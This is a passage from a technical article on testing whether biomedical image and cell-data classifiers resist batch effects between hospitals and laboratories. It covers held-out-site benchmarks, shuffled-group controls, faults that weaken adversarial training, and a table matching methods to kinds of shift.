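The drop in accuracy can be severe. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinarily trained network was 96.6% accurate on new images from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on the two held-out hospitals, or about 71% over all their images. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) reports 83.26% on unseen hospitals for a method that suppresses staining differences correlated with the label, compared with about 81.7% for its own ordinary baseline. The gap between the two papers' ordinary networks is almost seven times the new method's gain of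 1.6 points, so a comparison means little unless both models share a network, a tuning procedure and a stopping rule. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) at least used the same small network throughout. Its method, which explicitly models the differences between hospitals, had the highest accuracy on the held-out hospitals.

Better features can remove most of the problem. *HypCBC* (2026) trained small classifiers on the output of DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model whose weights stayed fixed. On data from the test hospital, ordinary training reached an area under the curve of 98.32%, and group distributionally robust optimisation reached 98.22%. On retinal photographs from a new data set, the figures were 78.40% and 77.46%, so neither result gives a reason to prefer the group method.

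However, the area under the curve may not reveal the failure a batch effect causes, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the single-gene example, a shift of 0.8 makes the classifier misdiagnose every type A tumour, but the area under the curve stays at 100% because type B tumours still give higher readings. A test for shared shifts should therefore also report accuracy at the threshold the hospital will use.

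When there are too few hospitals to hold many out, one can inspect the features instead. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) compare each image's distance to images of the same tissue type from other hospitals with its distance to images of a different tissue type from the same hospital. If the second distance is shorter, the hospital influences the features more than the biology does. Among 20 pathology models tested on Camelyon images, this was true of 9% to 99% of images, depending on the model. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from any model's features with at least 91% balanced accuracy. Models that did better on the distance comparison tended to lose less accuracy when hospital and diagnosis were correlated in the training data.

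### Holding out laboratories

Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer (2026), in *BatchBench*, hold out four of the 13 centres that produced a large collection of cell images. The classifier must identify which of 2,000 compounds the cells received. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Method | All test images | Eight control compounds | 293 reference compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
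| Ordinary training | 17.5 | 46.5 | 1.2 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 17.0 | 46.5 | 0.3 |
| Covariance matching | 20.1 | 50.2 | 3.4 |
| Renormalisation | 24.4 | 64.6 | 1.9 |
| Training for renormalisation | 26.0 | 66.5 | 3.5 |

In domain-adversarial training, the opponent leaves the data unchanged and tries to identify the centre from the network's features, while the network learns to prevent this. Covariance matching aligns the features' covariances across centres. The last method already applies renormalisation during training, to groups of images from the same centre. None of the paper's eight entries trains against a shared displacement or a Wasserstein ball, so testing both on the benchmark is an obvious next step.

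The overall figures mostly reflect performance on the eight control compounds, which account for about 96% of the correct answers from ordinary training. These compounds have thousands of training images each and usually occupy fixed positions on the plate, so a gain on them may come partly from recognising the position. All methods do badly on the reference compounds, where a robust method would be most useful.

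A gain on new laboratories should also be compared with the gain on familiar ones. In the three-channel experiment by Tong and colleagues, the shared adversary raised accuracy by 10.9 points on new batches and by 17.4 points, from 34.1% to 51.5%, on new images from the training batches. The gap between familiar and new batches therefore grew from 5.4 to 11.9 points. The classifier improved, but much of the improvement did not come from resisting batch effects. Group distributionally robust optimisation scored 22.5% on the same benchmark's leaderboard, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training.

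*MorphoHELM* (2026) scores the same biological task at increasing levels of difficulty, for example by excluding all matches from the same experimental batch. The fall in performance from one level to the next measures sensitivity to technical variation. A model that ignores its input would show no fall, so the scores themselves are needed to show whether the model detects any biology.

With four laboratories, the modeller can leave out each in turn, but this gives only four measurements, however many samples each laboratory supplies. Suppose that a method changes accuracy by 2, −1, 4 and 3 points. The mean gain is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.4 points. This interval is approximate because the four training sets overlap. The modeller should choose the cap, the penalty and the group cost using a different laboratory from the one used for the final score.

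### Shuffling the groups

A method may improve accuracy on data from a new laboratory only because it adds noise, trains for longer or uses larger perturbations. One can check whether the groups matter by assigning the samples to groups at random, retraining with the same settings and repeating the test. If the gain remains, it did not come from the group structure.

*Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) tests two existing methods that rely on labels stating which medical centre each image came from, by training them with those labels shuffled. On prostate scans from a new centre, both methods did significantly worse than with the correct labels. This is evidence that the methods used real differences between centres, but also that they depend on accurate records.

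The shuffle must keep related samples together, so if a patient supplied several, all of them should move to the new group. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) does this by giving each participant one random diagnosis for all of that person's recordings. In one comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people, the area under the curve was 0.836 with the real diagnoses and averaged 0.503 over 100 shuffles. None of the shuffles did as well as the real diagnoses, so the p-value was 1/101. In a harder comparison between two forms of dementia, one model scored 0.670 with the real diagnoses, against an average of 0.517 for the shuffles. The p-value was 0.099, too high to rule out chance, although 0.670 on its own might have looked like a modest success.

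For a group cost, the shuffle should also keep the size of each group and its number of samples from each class. Otherwise a change in the class mix could also alter the adversary's strength.

Members of a shuffled group still share a displacement, as in the random heaps of Mummadi and colleagues, so the comparison also needs a third version with separate displacements. If real and shuffled groups do equally well and both beat separate displacements, sharing helps but the laboratory records add nothing. One would expect this if the new laboratory shifts all the training data alike. If real groups do better than shuffled ones, the differences between laboratories matter too.

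Retraining a network 100 times is rarely practical, and with 19 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. A quicker first check is to take a trained model and compute A within each real group and within many shuffled groups. This shows whether samples from the same laboratory have unusually similar gradients, but not whether training on those groups will help.

### Faults that make a model look robust

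Several faults can weaken the adversary without producing an error message. One is a shared shift that overfits its minibatch. In the earlier example with batches of 64, the shift achieves 0.16 of the per-sample gain on the samples used to find it, but only 0.06 on new ones. With 5,000 fitting samples, the two figures are almost equal. If the shift is overfitting, the loss rises much more on the fitting samples than on the scoring samples.

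Gradient masking is harder to spot. The network's gradients become uninformative, so gradient ascent fails to find harmful displacements. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared accuracy under a standard gradient attack with accuracy under AutoAttack. The difference was 0.4 points for the convex-potential map, 3.55 for separate ascent and 6.07 for the unrestricted map. They write that the small gap certifies a genuine gain in robustness. That claim is too strong, because both attacks could miss the same weakness. AutoAttack also chooses a separate displacement for each image. To test a shared shift, one can instead try a list of candidates without using gradients, such as the measured differences between pairs of laboratories. If any of these does more harm than the fitted shift of the same length, the gradient search has missed a worse shift.

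A penalty that is too high is easier to detect because the samples barely move. The loss on the perturbed training samples is almost the same as on the originals, and the model behaves like an ordinarily trained one. The training log should therefore record the root-mean-square displacement of the samples, in the same units as the measured differences between laboratories. If laboratories differ by 0.8 and the adversary moves samples by 0.001, a good score on unaltered data is not evidence of robustness.

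Attack code can also weaken the adversary by averaging the loss over the minibatch, which divides each sample's gradient by the number of samples. Averaging is the default in common software. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four image classifiers with minibatches of 1 to 128 images. Against one of them, InceptionV3, the success rate fell from 94.54% for single images to 85.47% for minibatches of 128. Summing the loss removed the effect without extra computation. Their attack rescales each step to a fixed length, which would cancel the division in exact arithmetic. They attribute the loss of strength to vanishing gradients, and lower numerical precision weakened the attacks further.

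The fault can be much worse with a transport penalty. If the code averages the loss over m samples but sums the displacement penalties, sample i moves by g_i/(2λm) instead of g_i/(2λ). In a minibatch of 128, every displacement is 128 times too short. Averaging both terms gives the right optimum, but each gradient step is shorter, so a fixed number of steps may stop well before reaching it. For a single shared shift δ with a single penalty λ‖δ‖², the mean loss is correct, because summing the loss would make the penalty m times too weak.

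One can detect the error in a per-sample attack by attacking the same image alone and in a large minibatch, with the network's internal means and variances frozen. The two displacements should match. This check has to be run with the group cost switched off, because a group cost can legitimately make them differ.

### Matching the method to the expected shift

The table lists a reasonable first choice for each kind of shift. Every comparison should include ordinary training, as well as renormalisation when the new laboratory supplies enough samples.

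| Expected shift | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown vector added to all new data | Universal perturbation with a cap | No protection against changes that vary between samples |
| A shift and a change of scale in each laboratory | One diagonal affine map per laboratory | An uneven class mix lets the adversary move the classes apart or together |
| A shared shift with small individual errors | Shared shift plus tightly capped individual displacements, or C_κ | If κ is too low, individual movements still do most of the harm |
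| Different amounts of change in the same few features | Group norm | Opposed movements cost no more than shared ones |
| A few hidden factors that affect many features | Nuclear norm | The adversary may remove real biological differences |
| A compact cluster that moves to a new region | Submodular cost over a short list of candidates | The discount depends on the list, and the method is untested in robust training |
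| A new mixture of known groups | Group distributionally robust optimisation | No protection against a shift outside the known groups |
| Known groups that each shift a little | A set of shared shifts around each group | The new group may lie outside every set |
| Separate changes to each sample, including attacks | Ordinary adversarial training or a per-sample Wasserstein ball | Needless caution if the real shift is shared |
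| An unknown shift, with a large batch available from the new laboratory | Renormalisation | Poor estimates from small batches |
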